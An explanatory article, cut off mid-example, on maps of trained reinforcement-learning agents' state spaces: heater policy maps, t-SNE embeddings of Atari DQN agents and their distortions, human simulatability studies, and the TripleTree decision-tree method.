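# Maps of a trained agent's state space and whether they help people understand and predict its behaviour

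## What a map of an agent's states shows and how understanding is tested

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Researchers call the trained program an agent. Its rule for choosing actions is usually stored in a neural network with too many numbers for anyone to read, and the rule covers far more situations than anyone could check. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make such agents understandable to people. Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers in this field in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*.

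One way to help people understand a trained agent is to give them a map that divides the situations the agent could meet into a few regions, within each of which it behaves in much the same way. Whether this works depends on both the map and the person studying it, so researchers have to test both.

### A heater in three colours

For example, an agent might control the electric heater in one room. Every 15 minutes, it reads the indoor and outdoor temperatures and sets the heater to off, half power or full power. Each pair of readings is a state, so 19 °C indoors and 5 °C outdoors is one state, and 19 °C indoors and 4 °C outdoors is another. The state space is the set of all pairs that could occur. After each step, the agent receives a reward, which in this example is a negative number that falls further below zero the more electricity the heater uses and the further the room is below a comfortable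 20 °C.

The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. For example, a trained agent might turn the heater off if the room is at 21 °C or above, run it at full power if the room is colder than that and the air outside is below freezing, and run it at half power otherwise. A map of this policy has outdoor temperature along the bottom and indoor temperature up the side, with every point coloured by the action the agent takes there. It has a grey band across the top (off), a red block at the lower left (full power) and an orange block at the lower right (half power). The three regions cover the map without overlapping, so they form a partition of the state space.

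A reader could try to predict four things from this map. The next action is the easiest. The state with 19 °C indoors and 5 °C outdoors lies in the orange block, so the heater will run at half power. The map also makes it easy to work out which change of state would change the action, because the reader only has to find the nearest border. From the same point, a room two degrees warmer would turn the heater off, and a fall of more than five degrees outside would switch it to full power.

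To predict the next region, the reader also has to know that a heated room warms up and so moves towards the grey band. The colours don't show how long that takes, or whether full power is enough to reach the band on a very cold night. Arrows between the regions would help.

The last prediction is how well things will go. Researchers measure this by a state's value, the total future reward expected from it, with later reward usually counting for less. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, and heating through an endless hard frost earns a reward of −1 per step, the value is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 and so on, which adds up to −10. In mild weather, with a reward of −0.5 per step, it would be −5. Two points in the red block, one just below freezing and one at −20 °C, can differ greatly in value and still have the same colour, so the reader needs a second map, shaded by value.

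*Experimental analysis of data-driven control for a building heating system* (2015) includes real maps much like this one, for a learned controller of two air conditioners in a laboratory room. Each panel covers one forecast of the outdoor temperature and plots the time of day against the indoor temperature. Black marks where the agent switches the heating on, and white marks where it does not. After two days of data, the panels looked nearly the same whatever the forecast. After sixteen days, the black area was smaller under a cold forecast than under a warm one. This makes sense because a room loses stored heat faster in cold weather, so heating it early while electricity is cheap saves less money. The engineers could see this difference in the maps without waiting for the same weather to return.

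### More variables than a page can hold

Maps use those separate panels because a page has two dimensions and most state spaces have more. Even the modest heating agent in *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025), trained on a simulated heat pump, has a state with four parts: the hour, the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the lowest temperature that counts as comfortable. With two of these on the page and ten settings for each of the other two, a complete set would have 100 panels.

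Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, divided the state spaces of several agents into cells. One agent had to cross a square to a goal while avoiding a pit, and its state was its position, so they could draw the whole policy. For a simulated two-legged walker, they had to pick two variables and chose the horizontal and vertical speed of its body. Showing every combination of the other 22 variables, at ten settings each, would take 10²² panels. They could see where the cells crowded together but found it harder to work out why, since any of those 22 variables might be responsible.

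Mapmakers therefore leave things out. They can hold the hidden variables fixed (a slice), flatten them onto the page (a projection), or give up ordinary axes and place similar states close together (an embedding). If a projection removed the heater map's outdoor axis, the red and orange blocks would overlap, and a reader could no longer tell half power from full. Instead of a flat map, *ORCAID* (2026) offers a tool in which the user sets the state by hand, for instance by posing a simulated hopping robot, and the screen displays the region and the formula that applies there. However, the user sees only one state at a time and has to build up the overall picture from memory.

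### Fidelity and legibility

Many maps show a surrogate, a simpler model that researchers fit to imitate the agent, rather than the agent itself. The usual measure of how well the surrogate imitates the agent is fidelity, the share of tested states in which both choose the same action. Legibility is separate from fidelity and concerns how often a person reads the map correctly.

Suppose that an agent has two actions, that the map matches it in 94% of states, and that a reader reads the map correctly 90% of the time, with the two kinds of error independent of each other. The reader predicts the agent correctly in

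0.94 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.852,

or 85.2% of states. The second term covers the lucky cases in which the map is wrong and the reader misreads it, which with only two actions lands on the right answer. A perfect map would raise the total to 90%, and a perfect reader would raise it to 94%, so in this case there is more to gain from a clearer drawing than from a more exact one. Extra detail can even do harm. A map with 99% fidelity that people read correctly only 75% of the time yields 74.5%.

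Independence is a convenient assumption that may well be wrong. If the reader's mistakes never coincided with the map's, the total would be 84%. If the reader also made a mistake in every state where the map did, it would be 96%, better than the map. That could happen if people use what they already know about heating to overrule the map.

Fidelity also has limits as a measure. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted several kinds of surrogate to game-playing agents. One of their agents for the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man took the same action at every step, so every surrogate matched it trivially. In a moon-landing game, a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions about the state) agreed with one agent in 78% of states and a logistic regression in 73%. Yet when they played in the agent's place, the tree earned 45.6% of the agent's reward and the regression 198.4%. Agreement counts every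 state equally, but a wrong choice near the ground presumably reduces the reward more than one high up.

The same researchers tested whether 50 people could follow a decision tree. Participants received Ms. Pac-Man states and the tree, and had to work out which action the tree would output. An answer was correct if it matched the tree's action, even if the original agent would have acted differently. The tree's inputs were 16 unnamed outputs of a neural network, so a person could follow a branch such as "feature 13 is at most 0.81" without knowing what was happening in the maze. The published drawings show only three levels for readability, but the fidelity figures are for the full trees.

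Van Puyvelde and colleagues explicitly assume that a surrogate tree with fewer nodes is easier to interpret, and they report no test with people. The assumption is reasonable up to a point. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes an earlier experiment on models of house prices in which people could work out the output of a weighted sum with two terms but not of one with eight. This suggests that size matters, but it does not establish how large a tree or map people can manage.

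### Asking people

The most direct test of understanding is to ask a person to predict what the agent will do before seeing it act. Researchers who study explanations of AI models call a model simulatable if a person can predict its outputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, the person predicts the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for a changed input. For the heater, the person might learn that it runs at half power at 5 °C outdoors and then predict what it would do at −5 °C.

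Hase and Bansal studied classifiers of text and tables rather than agents, but their precautions also apply to tests of agent maps. They tested people on different cases from the ones explained, because an explanation often reveals the model's output for the case it explains. A map coloured by action has the same problem, since people can find the next action by looking up a colour. They also measured each person's accuracy before and after the explanations, and balanced the cases so that people could not score well by guessing. Without that balance, if the heater is off in 85% of the test states, someone who always answers "off" scores 85% without seeing the map.

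Other tests are less demanding or measure something different. Factual questions check whether people can read the drawing ("At what indoor temperature does the heater switch off?"). In search tasks, people look for a situation, such as a state in which the heater runs at full power although the room is already at 20 °C. Ratings record opinions, such as how well people feel they can predict the agent. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants rated their agreement with the statement that they could "anticipate the agents' next moves", and the average was 4.00.

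How well people feel they understand an explanation is a poor guide to how well they can use it. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained Ms. Pac-Man agents on four different goals, one of which was to lose a life as fast as possible, and asked 100 people to identify the goal from an explanation. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. People were right 53.0% of the time with video clips of the agent in similar situations and 28.7% of the time with a sentence naming its next action, yet they rated their understanding of the two almost the same, at 3.56 and 3.50 out of 5. A forecast of future rewards had the lowest ratings of the four explanations but the second-highest accuracy (34.9%). Some participants found the instructions confusing, and each answered only four questions per explanation, so the exact percentages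 are somewhat uncertain.

Two other studies suggest the same. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation higher predicted better afterwards, though their margins of error do not rule out a modest link. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), the quality of people's decisions differed significantly between types of explanation, but their overall satisfaction did not. On a question about seeing how their feedback had changed the agent, participants gave the higher rating to a type of explanation that led to worse decisions.

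Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue for testing explanations by measuring people's behaviour. They start from an explanation's purpose and audience, since a developer looking for a fault needs something different from a person working alongside the agent. An explanation succeeds if it changes what its audience can do, a property they call actionability. Good ratings do not show that an explanation does this, because ratings record opinions and vary with the wording of the questions and who answers them. For explanations meant to help find faults, Gyevnar and Towers propose five measures, applied here to the heater.

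| Measure | Example for the heater | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which setting comes next at 19 °C indoors and 5 °C outdoors? | People may guess it, and one action reveals little about a long run |
| Goal | Does the agent aim for low bills or for a warm room at any price? | Requires several agents with different rewards |
| Sub-goal | Is the agent warming the room up or holding it steady? | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
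| Counterfactual | What change in the readings would switch the heater off? | The smallest such change is expensive to compute |
| Time taken | How long did the person need to answer? | Very noisy |

For people who work with an agent, the paper suggests measuring the team's score, its speed and how often its members get in each other's way. It also supports keeping ratings, because opinions affect whether anyone adopts a tool, and comparing them with performance shows who is confidently wrong. It recommends that every study include a group that receives no explanation, which is the only way to tell how much of a good score comes from guesswork or common sense. The paper is an argument illustrated with an invented game and reports no experiment of its own.

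Few researchers test their explanations with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found 128 with a human study, or 0.7%. Saulières found a higher share in reinforcement learning, 55 of 238 works, but that collection was hand-picked, while the larger one came from a keyword search. Cost is one reason human studies are rare, and some researchers now have language models make the predictions instead of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can make predictions without using the explanation. For example, a language model could use what it learned about heaters in training to predict a heating agent's behaviour well, even if the map were useless.

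## Maps of what a game-playing network treats as similar

A map of a heating agent's states can use any two of the few numbers the agent reads as its axes. This doesn't work for an agent that plays a video game from the screen, because it reads thousands of pixels and no two of them would make useful axes. Researchers usually use an embedding instead, which places similar states close together. They often measure similarity inside the agent's neural network rather than on the screen, so the map shows which situations the network treats alike.

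In a well-known early example from 2015, DeepMind trained a network called the deep Q-network, or DQN, on 49 Atari 2600 games. DQN estimates the value of each possible action from the screen, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Just before those estimates, the network's last hidden layer reduces the screen to 512 numbers. DeepMind collected these numbers from two hours of the agent's play in Space Invaders and 30 minutes of a person's, then used an algorithm called t-SNE to plot the states on a plane. The person's states and the agent's fell into overlapping clusters, which suggested that what the network had learned also applied to states reached by another player.

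The last hidden layer is a sensible one to map because the network's value estimate for each action is essentially a weighted sum of that layer's 512 numbers. States with nearly the same numbers therefore get nearly the same value for every action. States with very different numbers can also get the same values, because different numbers can add up to the same total. A cluster can contain states with different chosen actions, unlike a block on the heater map, where every state had the same action. When two actions are almost tied, a tiny difference between neighbouring states can change which one the network chooses, so readers still need the points coloured by action to predict the next action.

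Two states can look alike on the screen and still call for opposite actions. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) gives an example from Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine. Surfacing refills the oxygen if the submarine has picked up a diver but loses a life if it hasn't, and only a few pixels show whether a diver is on board. A map based on pixels would put these two situations side by side, while one based on a well-trained network should separate them.

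### How t-SNE places the points

*Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced the algorithm behind most of these maps. t-SNE is designed to place points on a plane so that each has roughly the same neighbours as it had in the original space.

It begins by turning distances into probabilities. Imagine that each state picks one other state as its neighbour and is more likely to pick a near one. State i picks state j with probability

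p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all other states),

where d(i,j) is the distance between the two sets of 512 numbers and σᵢ controls how quickly the chance falls off with distance. Take a state with only two others around it, at distances 1 and 3, and let σ be 1. Their weights are 0.607 and 0.011, so the state picks the nearer one 98% of the time.

The user sets a number called the perplexity, which is roughly how many neighbours each state should have. (Formally, it is 2 raised to the entropy of the probabilities. It is about 1.1 in the example, and would be 2 for two equally likely neighbours.) Typical settings are between 5 and 50. The algorithm then finds the σ that produces this perplexity for each state separately, so σ is larger for states in sparse regions than for states in crowded ones. Finally, the algorithm averages the two directions to give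 each pair a single similarity, p(i,j).

Next, the algorithm scatters the points at random in a small clump on the plane and works out how similar each pair looks there. It uses a different formula for this, in which two points at map distance m have a weight of 1/(1 + m²). Dividing by the total over all pairs gives the map similarity, q(i,j). The algorithm then moves the points little by little to reduce the mismatch

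C = Σ p(i,j) log [p(i,j) / q(i,j)],

summed over all pairs. Van der Maaten and Hinton compare the process to a set of springs. A pair of points pulls together if the map has them too far apart and pushes away if it has them too close. Their own maps took 1,000 rounds of this.

t-SNE is good at keeping neighbours together but much less reliable about long distances, because it penalises the two kinds of error unequally. Separating two close neighbours incurs a large penalty because their p is large, while placing two dissimilar states near each other incurs a small one.

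The map uses a different formula because a plane has less room than the original space. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all lie equally far from one another, but in a plane only three can. If the map used the same bell-shaped curve as the original space, many moderately distant points would be crushed together in the middle. The weight 1/(1 + m²) falls off more slowly, which lets them spread out. In the example, the near state is about 55 times as likely a neighbour as the far one. If the near state sits at distance 1 on the map, its weight is 0.5, so the far state needs a weight of about 0.009, which puts it at distance 10.4. The far state was three times as far away as the near one in the original space, and it is about ten times as far away on the map. The real algorithm balances all pairs at once, so it would not produce exactly these distances, but this stretching helps explain the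 white gaps between t-SNE clusters.

The method works very well for finding neighbours. Van der Maaten and Hinton tried to identify handwritten digits by looking at the nearest other image. They got 5.75% of the digits wrong when they measured nearness with all 784 pixels, and 5.13% wrong when they used only positions on a two-dimensional map made with a variant of t-SNE for large collections.

### What the maps showed in three Atari games

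Zahavy and colleagues turned these pictures into a method for studying agents. They trained DQN agents on Breakout, Seaquest and Pac-Man, recorded 120,000 states, compressed the 512 numbers for each state to 50 to save computing time, and ran t-SNE on the result. They also wrote programs to extract facts from each game screen, such as the position of the ball or the amount of oxygen left. Their viewer lets a user colour the points by any of these facts or by the agent's value estimate, click on a point to see the game at that moment, and step forwards or backwards through play. It also displays a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affected the value estimate. Finally, the user analyses the results by hand.

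In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball gets above it and destroys many bricks with little risk of falling past the paddle. Three clusters on the map contained states in which the agent was digging on the left, and they differed in the ball's position and direction. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until it had finished the tunnel. It then moved to a second group of clusters, always through the same small spot on the map. The value estimate rose as the tunnel neared completion. A reader who finds a new state among the digging clusters can therefore predict the agent's behaviour for some time ahead, which they could not do from the colour of a single action.

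One small cluster came from a bug in the game software that sometimes let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states high values, as it did states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had learned something about how the game unfolds and was not just sorting images by appearance.

The Seaquest map was more useful for finding faults. Human experts score about 100,000 points in this game, and DQN scored about 5,000. Killing an enemy earns points immediately, whereas rescuing divers earns points only after the player has collected six and brought them to the surface. When the researchers coloured the map by value, the estimates varied with the oxygen level and the number of enemies but were no higher when a diver was on board or within reach. The agent never collected more than two divers and never explored the bottom of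 the screen. It had learned to use a diver to refill its oxygen, but it apparently had not learned that collecting divers could earn points. The saliency maps suggested that it sometimes mistook divers for enemies.

In Pac-Man, the clusters followed the four bonus bricks in the corners of the maze. The agent went to the bottom left, then the top right, then the bottom right and the top left. A separate chart supported this reading by showing that the agent collected each brick at very regular times. States in which a bonus box was visible had low estimated values, although the box was worth 100 points. This happened because training capped every reward at 1, so the agent could not learn that the box was especially valuable.

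Much of this would be the same if t-SNE had arranged the points differently, because the values came from the network, the oxygen levels from the game and the order of events from the recording. The map helped the researchers decide where to look. The number of clusters and the gaps between them are less certain because they depend on the arrangement. So does the broader claim by Zahavy and colleagues that DQN succeeds because it sorts states into a hierarchy of regions. They also drew and interpreted the clusters themselves, with many possible colourings to choose from. A follow-up, *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016), uses an algorithm to find the clusters and estimate how likely the agent is to move from one to another.

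Unlike the heater map, these maps also don't show how much a state would have to change before the agent chose a different action. Directions on a t-SNE map have no fixed meaning, so a reader can see that two clusters are neighbours but not what change in the game would move a state from one to the other. Comparing screenshots from the two clusters may suggest an answer, but the reader then has to test it.

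### Why gaps and repeated runs can mislead

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, ran t-SNE on simple data with known structure. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, t-SNE drew the two at about the same size. This happens because t-SNE gives each point its own neighbourhood width, σ, which expands crowded regions and shrinks sparse ones. A large cluster on a t-SNE map of an agent's states therefore does not mean that the network's representations of those states vary widely.

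They also made three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50 the map showed these distances fairly well, but at lower settings the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the settings they tried showed the distances well. When they mapped 500 random points with no clusters, a perplexity of 2 produced convincing clumps.

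Repeated runs of t-SNE can also produce different maps. The algorithm starts from random positions and makes only small improvements, so different starts can lead it to different arrangements that no small move would improve. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on points along a knotted loop. At a perplexity of 2, two runs produced a closed circle and three broke the loop in different places. At 50, all five results looked the same apart from being turned or flipped. Van der Maaten and Hinton acknowledged this problem in their original paper but found that the quality of the maps varied little between runs. Both findings can be true because two maps can preserve neighbours equally well while putting the clusters in different places.

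A more serious problem is that the gaps can be almost entirely an artefact. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that data with arbitrarily weak clusters can produce exactly the same map as data with strong ones. The proof relies on the fact that adding the same amount to every squared distance doesn't change p(j|i). In the earlier example, the squared distances were 1 and 9. If every squared distance grows by 100, these become 101 and 109. Both weights shrink by the same factor, which cancels when the algorithm divides by their sum, so the probabilities and the map stay the same. But the actual distances are now 10.05 and 10.44, so the "far" state is only 4% further away than the near one.

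The silhouette score measures the effect by comparing each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means perfectly separated clusters, and 0 means no clusters. In one set of 100 points, the t-SNE map had two obvious clusters and a score of 0.918, while the original data scored 0.006.

When all distances are nearly equal, tiny changes to them can also change the whole map. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points at equal distances from one another, changed the squared distances by at most 1%, and obtained maps with completely different shapes. In another test, they drew 400 points from two well-separated groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE displayed the groups correctly. When they added one point in the middle, the two clusters disappeared from the map. Principal component analysis, an older method that projects the data onto the directions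 in which they vary most, still showed both groups.

t-SNE also represents outliers poorly. It gives every point some neighbours, however far away they are, and then places the point near them. Bergam and colleagues proved that a t-SNE map cannot show one point as extremely far from all the rest, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters. Someone checking an agent for unusual situations could therefore miss the strangest state in the recording, because the map may place it among ordinary ones.

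The clusters in the Atari maps may still be real. Earlier mathematical work, which Bergam and colleagues also discuss, showed that t-SNE displays clusters when the data contain well-separated ones. But a reader cannot tell from the picture alone whether the data contain such clusters. Anyone who has the agent's 512 numbers can check by computing the silhouette score on those instead of on the map. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers and reports that practitioners frequently use such maps to study how clusters relate to one another, although the maps often distort the distances between them.

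### Training the map along with the agent

Even a good t-SNE map is hard to use for prediction, because it has no rule for placing new states. To add a state that was not in the recording, someone has to run the algorithm again, and the result may be different. A more recent design for video-game agents replaces t-SNE with a small neural network that takes the agent's internal features for a state and outputs a position on the plane. Training reduces a loss, which measures how badly the positions fail to preserve the similarities between states. Once trained, the network is a fixed rule that always puts the same state in the same place.

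The same design also divides the map into regions, so nobody has to outline clusters by hand. It assigns each state to the nearest of eight reference points, together called a codebook, which splits the plane into eight regions. The number eight is set in advance, so an agent with five distinct kinds of behaviour would still get up to eight regions, and one with 20 would have several kinds grouped together.

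The designers compared their map with t-SNE on about 25,000 states from CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs and jumps towards a coin at the far right of the level. The t-SNE maps were unstable when they changed either the random seed, which sets the starting positions, or the sample of states. The trained network does not have this problem, because a state's position no longer depends on which other states are on the map. A stable map can still be inaccurate, since the network can put a state in the wrong place every time, and reducing many dimensions to two still distorts some distances.

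To get this stability, the method trains the mapping network and the codebook together with the agent. Someone who already has a trained agent therefore cannot map it as it is, and has to train a new one with the extra parts built in. The new agent may behave much like the old one, but that needs checking. Zahavy and colleagues, by contrast, only recorded what their finished agents did.

The most interesting result came from Ninja, a platform game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a mushroom at the end of the level. The map indicated that the agent's behaviour was tied to the wall on the right-hand side, not to the mushroom. Someone who only watched the agent succeed would probably have assumed that it was heading for the mushroom. The two explanations predict the same actions and score as long as the mushroom is next to the wall, but different ones if a new level puts it somewhere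 else, which is when a correct prediction would be most useful.

A map alone can only suggest such an explanation, because objects that regularly appear together on the screen also appear together in a cluster. Removing one object at a time is a better test. Jumper, in which a rabbit searches for a carrot, suits this test because the screen also has a compass that points towards the carrot. If the state stays in the same region after only the carrot is deleted from the frame, that region does not depend on the carrot being visible, and the agent may be following the compass. If the state moves to another region, the carrot's visibility affects how the network represents the state. The fixed mapping network makes this test easy because it can place the edited frame directly. t-SNE would have to be run again, and the new run alone might move the point.

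### What people did with the maps

In a test of the eight-region map, 15 evaluators rated clips of the agent's play that came with descriptions of what the clips had in common. The mean ratings ranged from 4.10 to 4.50 out of 5. This suggests that the regions correspond to something people can recognise, at least once it has been pointed out to them. But the test is fairly easy to pass, because a description such as "the agent jumps towards a ledge" would fit many clips from a platform game. It would help to know how people rate the same clips with a description from a different region. The ratings also don't show whether people would have found the patterns on their own, or could sort new clips into the right regions or predict the agent's next move.

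*VISITOR* (Metz, Bykovets and colleagues, 2023) combines a map of states with a graph of rewards over time, pictures of the game and the probability of each action. The map uses UMAP, a relative of t-SNE that the researchers thought balanced local detail and overall layout better. Eight experts, most of them experienced in reinforcement learning, used the tool over two rounds. They studied one agent in Breakout, followed another through its training in Seaquest and compared two in Ms. Pac-Man, with about 20 minutes for each task.

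All eight experts found critical events in Breakout, such as the ball breaking through the wall, and six noticed that the agent narrowly missed balls it should have caught. In Seaquest, four out of five worked out that learning to refill the oxygen was the crucial skill, but only two realised that the agent had to collect divers first. However, everyone had the whole tool, so these counts do not show how much the map contributed.

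The map seems to have contributed little at first, since the experts relied mainly on the reward graph and the game pictures. Many found the map hard to interpret and sometimes overwhelming, and the researchers had to encourage them to use it. It helped in Seaquest, though, where two experts first noticed the refilling behaviour as a distinctive pattern on the map. After the first round, Metz and colleagues added clearer labels and a simplified view that highlights the points where the paths of different agents split. The four people in the second round gave this view an average rating of 5.5 out of 7.

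Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024), in *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a simpler map on people without expertise in reinforcement learning. They grouped the states from each agent's play into a few major ones, drew each as a small picture, and joined the pictures in the order they occurred. Unlike the Atari maps above, this one measures similarity with a separate network trained on the game images, so it shows which situations look alike but not how the agent's own network represents them. The tool also includes a slider with the same pictures in a row from left to right.

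Nine people with a background in computer science watched an animation of an agent playing and decided which of six recorded runs it matched. They did this for five games, once with the summary pictures and once with full animations of all six runs. Accuracy did not differ significantly in any game. Takagi and colleagues took this as a sign that the summaries kept the important information, but the study was too small to support much of a conclusion. With nine answers per format, a difference in any one game could have been significant only if at least five more people had been right with one format than with the other. People can also match runs by comparing pictures, without predicting what the agent will do next.

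Most participants found the tool useful, mainly because of the slider, which they used more often than the map. Some liked using the map to compare the shapes of different runs, but others complained of clutter, and one person wrote, "I did not find any purpose of using the map." The researchers suspect that the slider was easier because it shows events in chronological order. A map arranged by similarity breaks up that order, so the reader has to follow the lines to reconstruct it.

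## TripleTree, which divides states into boxes by action, value and movement

Readers can't tell from a t-SNE map what change of state would change the agent's behaviour. If the state consists of a few numbers with plain meanings, such as position and speed, a map can use those numbers as its axes, as the heater map did. Someone then has to decide where to put the borders between regions, which a person could do by eye for two variables but not for eight.

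A decision tree finds the borders automatically. It consists of yes-or-no questions that each compare one variable with a threshold, and the heater policy needs only two. If the room is at 21 °C or above, the heater is off. If not, the second question is whether the air outside is below freezing, which separates full power from half power. Each question cuts the map along a straight line parallel to an axis. The tree's end points, called leaves, are the grey, red and orange blocks of the heater map. With three variables, the lines become flat walls and the leaves become boxes. The same method works with more variables, although nobody can picture the boxes. Trees are the most common kind of surrogate in explainable reinforcement learning, and Saulières counts 17 works that use them.

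### How a tree chooses where to cut

Researchers usually grow a tree from a recording of the agent at work. The standard algorithm, CART, tries every variable and every threshold, and keeps the cut that leaves the actions on each side most alike. To compare cuts, it needs a number for how mixed a group of samples is. When the actions are separate options, this is usually the Gini impurity,

1 − Σp²,

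where p is the share of the samples with a given action and the sum runs over all the actions. It equals the chance that two samples picked at random have different actions, if the first goes back into the group before the second pick. A group with only one action scores 0.

If an agent driving a car accelerates in six of ten samples and brakes in the other four, the impurity of the samples is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. A cut at a certain speed might put five of the accelerating samples on one side, and the sixth on the other side with the four braking ones. The first group then has an impurity of 0 and the second has 1 − 0.2² − 0.8² = 0.32. Each group holds half of the samples, so the weighted average is 0.16, which is 0.32 lower than before the cut. CART chooses this cut unless another lowers the impurity further. It then repeats the search inside each group.

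CART evaluates only one cut at a time, so it can miss cuts that are useful only in combination. For example, a car might accelerate when it is on the left and moving right or on the right and moving left, and brake otherwise. On a map of position against speed, these actions form a two-by-two chessboard. If the samples are spread evenly, any single cut leaves both sides half accelerating and half braking, so no first cut scores better than another. Two levels of cuts through the middle would separate the actions perfectly, but CART's scoring doesn't favour the first cut needed to get there.

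### Why regions, and why boxes

Most trees fitted to agents record only which action the agent takes. In *TripleTree* (2020, presented at AAAI in 2021), Bewley and Lawry object that such a tree does not show how well things are going or where the agent is heading. The heater map also lacked this information. TripleTree grows a single tree whose boxes are as uniform as possible in action, value and movement together.

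The idea comes from the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, which treats an observation as a point in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as temperature or brightness. A natural property is a convex region of that space, meaning any point between two members is also a member. If two shades are red, for example, so is every shade between them. This helps explain how people can learn a concept from a few examples and apply it to new cases. Bewley and Lawry apply the idea to agents. If a region of the state space is convex and the agent behaves similarly throughout it, a person can think about the region as one thing instead of considering each state separately.

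Boxes are convex, but so are circles and triangles, so the theory does not obviously favour boxes. *Natural concepts in conceptual spaces* suggests a reason to prefer them when the dimensions are independent qualities, such as size and age. Distance is then arguably the sum of the differences along each dimension, like walking distance in a city with a grid of streets. By that measure, a point lies between two others if it is anywhere in the rectangle that has those two as opposite corners, so only boxes are convex.

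The theory has critics, including Hernández Conde in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*. TripleTree could still be useful if they are right, because its practical value depends on whether people can predict an agent from the boxes. The maps also don't fully fit the theory. The area in which an agent takes one action may have any shape, and the tree then has to cover it with many boxes. Each box is convex, but readers notice the shape of the whole area, which often isn't convex.

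### How TripleTree grows its tree

Bewley and Lawry treat the agent as a black box, recording only the sequence of states, actions and rewards. The method therefore works for any agent, including a hand-programmed one. However, it needs state variables with plain meanings, such as physical quantities, so it would not help much with the Ms. Pac-Man trees of Qian and colleagues, whose variables were unnamed outputs of a network.

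Because the samples are recorded in order, TripleTree can also calculate a value and a movement for each one. It estimates the value by adding up the rewards that followed the sample, with later ones counting for less. The movement is how much each variable changed between that state and the next. Each leaf stores its samples' most common action (or the average, for actions such as a throttle setting), average value and average movement.

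TripleTree measures impurity separately for action, value and movement. For action, it uses the Gini impurity. (The published formula subtracts each count from 1 instead of from the total, which is presumably a misprint, since it would give the ten samples above an impurity of −0.42.) For value, it uses the variance, which is half the average squared difference between two samples picked at random. For movement, it adds up the variances of the changes in each variable, after a rescaling meant to stop variables with large numbers from dominating.

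The algorithm then scores each possible cut. It calculates how much the cut lowers each impurity, as a share of that impurity in the whole recording, and adds these shares using weights the user chooses. If all the weight is on action, the result is an ordinary decision tree of the policy. The table below compares two imaginary first cuts.

| Cut | Action impurity removed | Value impurity removed | Movement impurity removed | Score with equal weights | Score with weights of 20%, 60% and 20% |
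|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By speed | 67% | 10% | 60% | 46% | 31% |
| By position | 20% | 70% | 20% | 37% | 50% |

TripleTree divides states by speed when action, value and movement have equal weight, and by position when value has most of the weight. Two people who choose different weights can therefore get different boxes from the same recording of the same agent, without either set being wrong.

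TripleTree also makes its cuts in a different order from CART, which finishes one branch before starting the next. TripleTree always cuts the leaf with the most total impurity, which is its impurity multiplied by its number of samples, and stops when it reaches a set number of leaves. A leaf with 1,000 samples and an impurity of 0.1 scores 100, so TripleTree cuts it before a leaf with 100 samples and an impurity of 0.5, which scores 50.

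This puts the detail where the agent spends its time, which helps in predicting typical behaviour. It is less useful for finding rare accidents, because a few dangerous samples may end up in one large, crude box. *dtControl2+ε* (2026) describes an alternative for trees that represent controllers. When choosing cuts, users can weight each state by the difference in value between its best and worst actions, which is an estimate of how serious an error there would be. A state where the choice of action hardly matters then has little influence, however often the agent visits it.

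Finally, TripleTree calculates where the agent goes when it leaves each box and how long it stays first. Suppose that the recording contains four visits to a box. Three of them, lasting 4, 6 and 8 steps, end with a move to box B, and one lasting 10 steps ends with a move to box C. The agent then goes to B with a probability of 75%, after 6 steps on average. Bewley and Lawry count visits and not steps, because otherwise the one long visit would raise the probability of C from 25% to 36%. These figures supply what the heater map lacked, namely which region comes next and when. They ignore how the agent entered the box, though, and an agent that comes in fast on one side may leave differently from one that drifts in on the other. (Other researchers draw such moves as a graph instead of on a map.)

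### Five maps of a road

Bewley and Lawry first tried the method on a simulated car on a straight road with a wall at each end. The state is the car's position, from 0 at the left wall to 3 at the right wall, and its speed, from −0.1 (moving left) to 0.1 (moving right). At each step, the agent pushes the car left or right, which changes its speed by 0.001. Hitting a wall ends the run and brings a reward or a penalty, and each earlier step earns an amount proportional to the car's speed.

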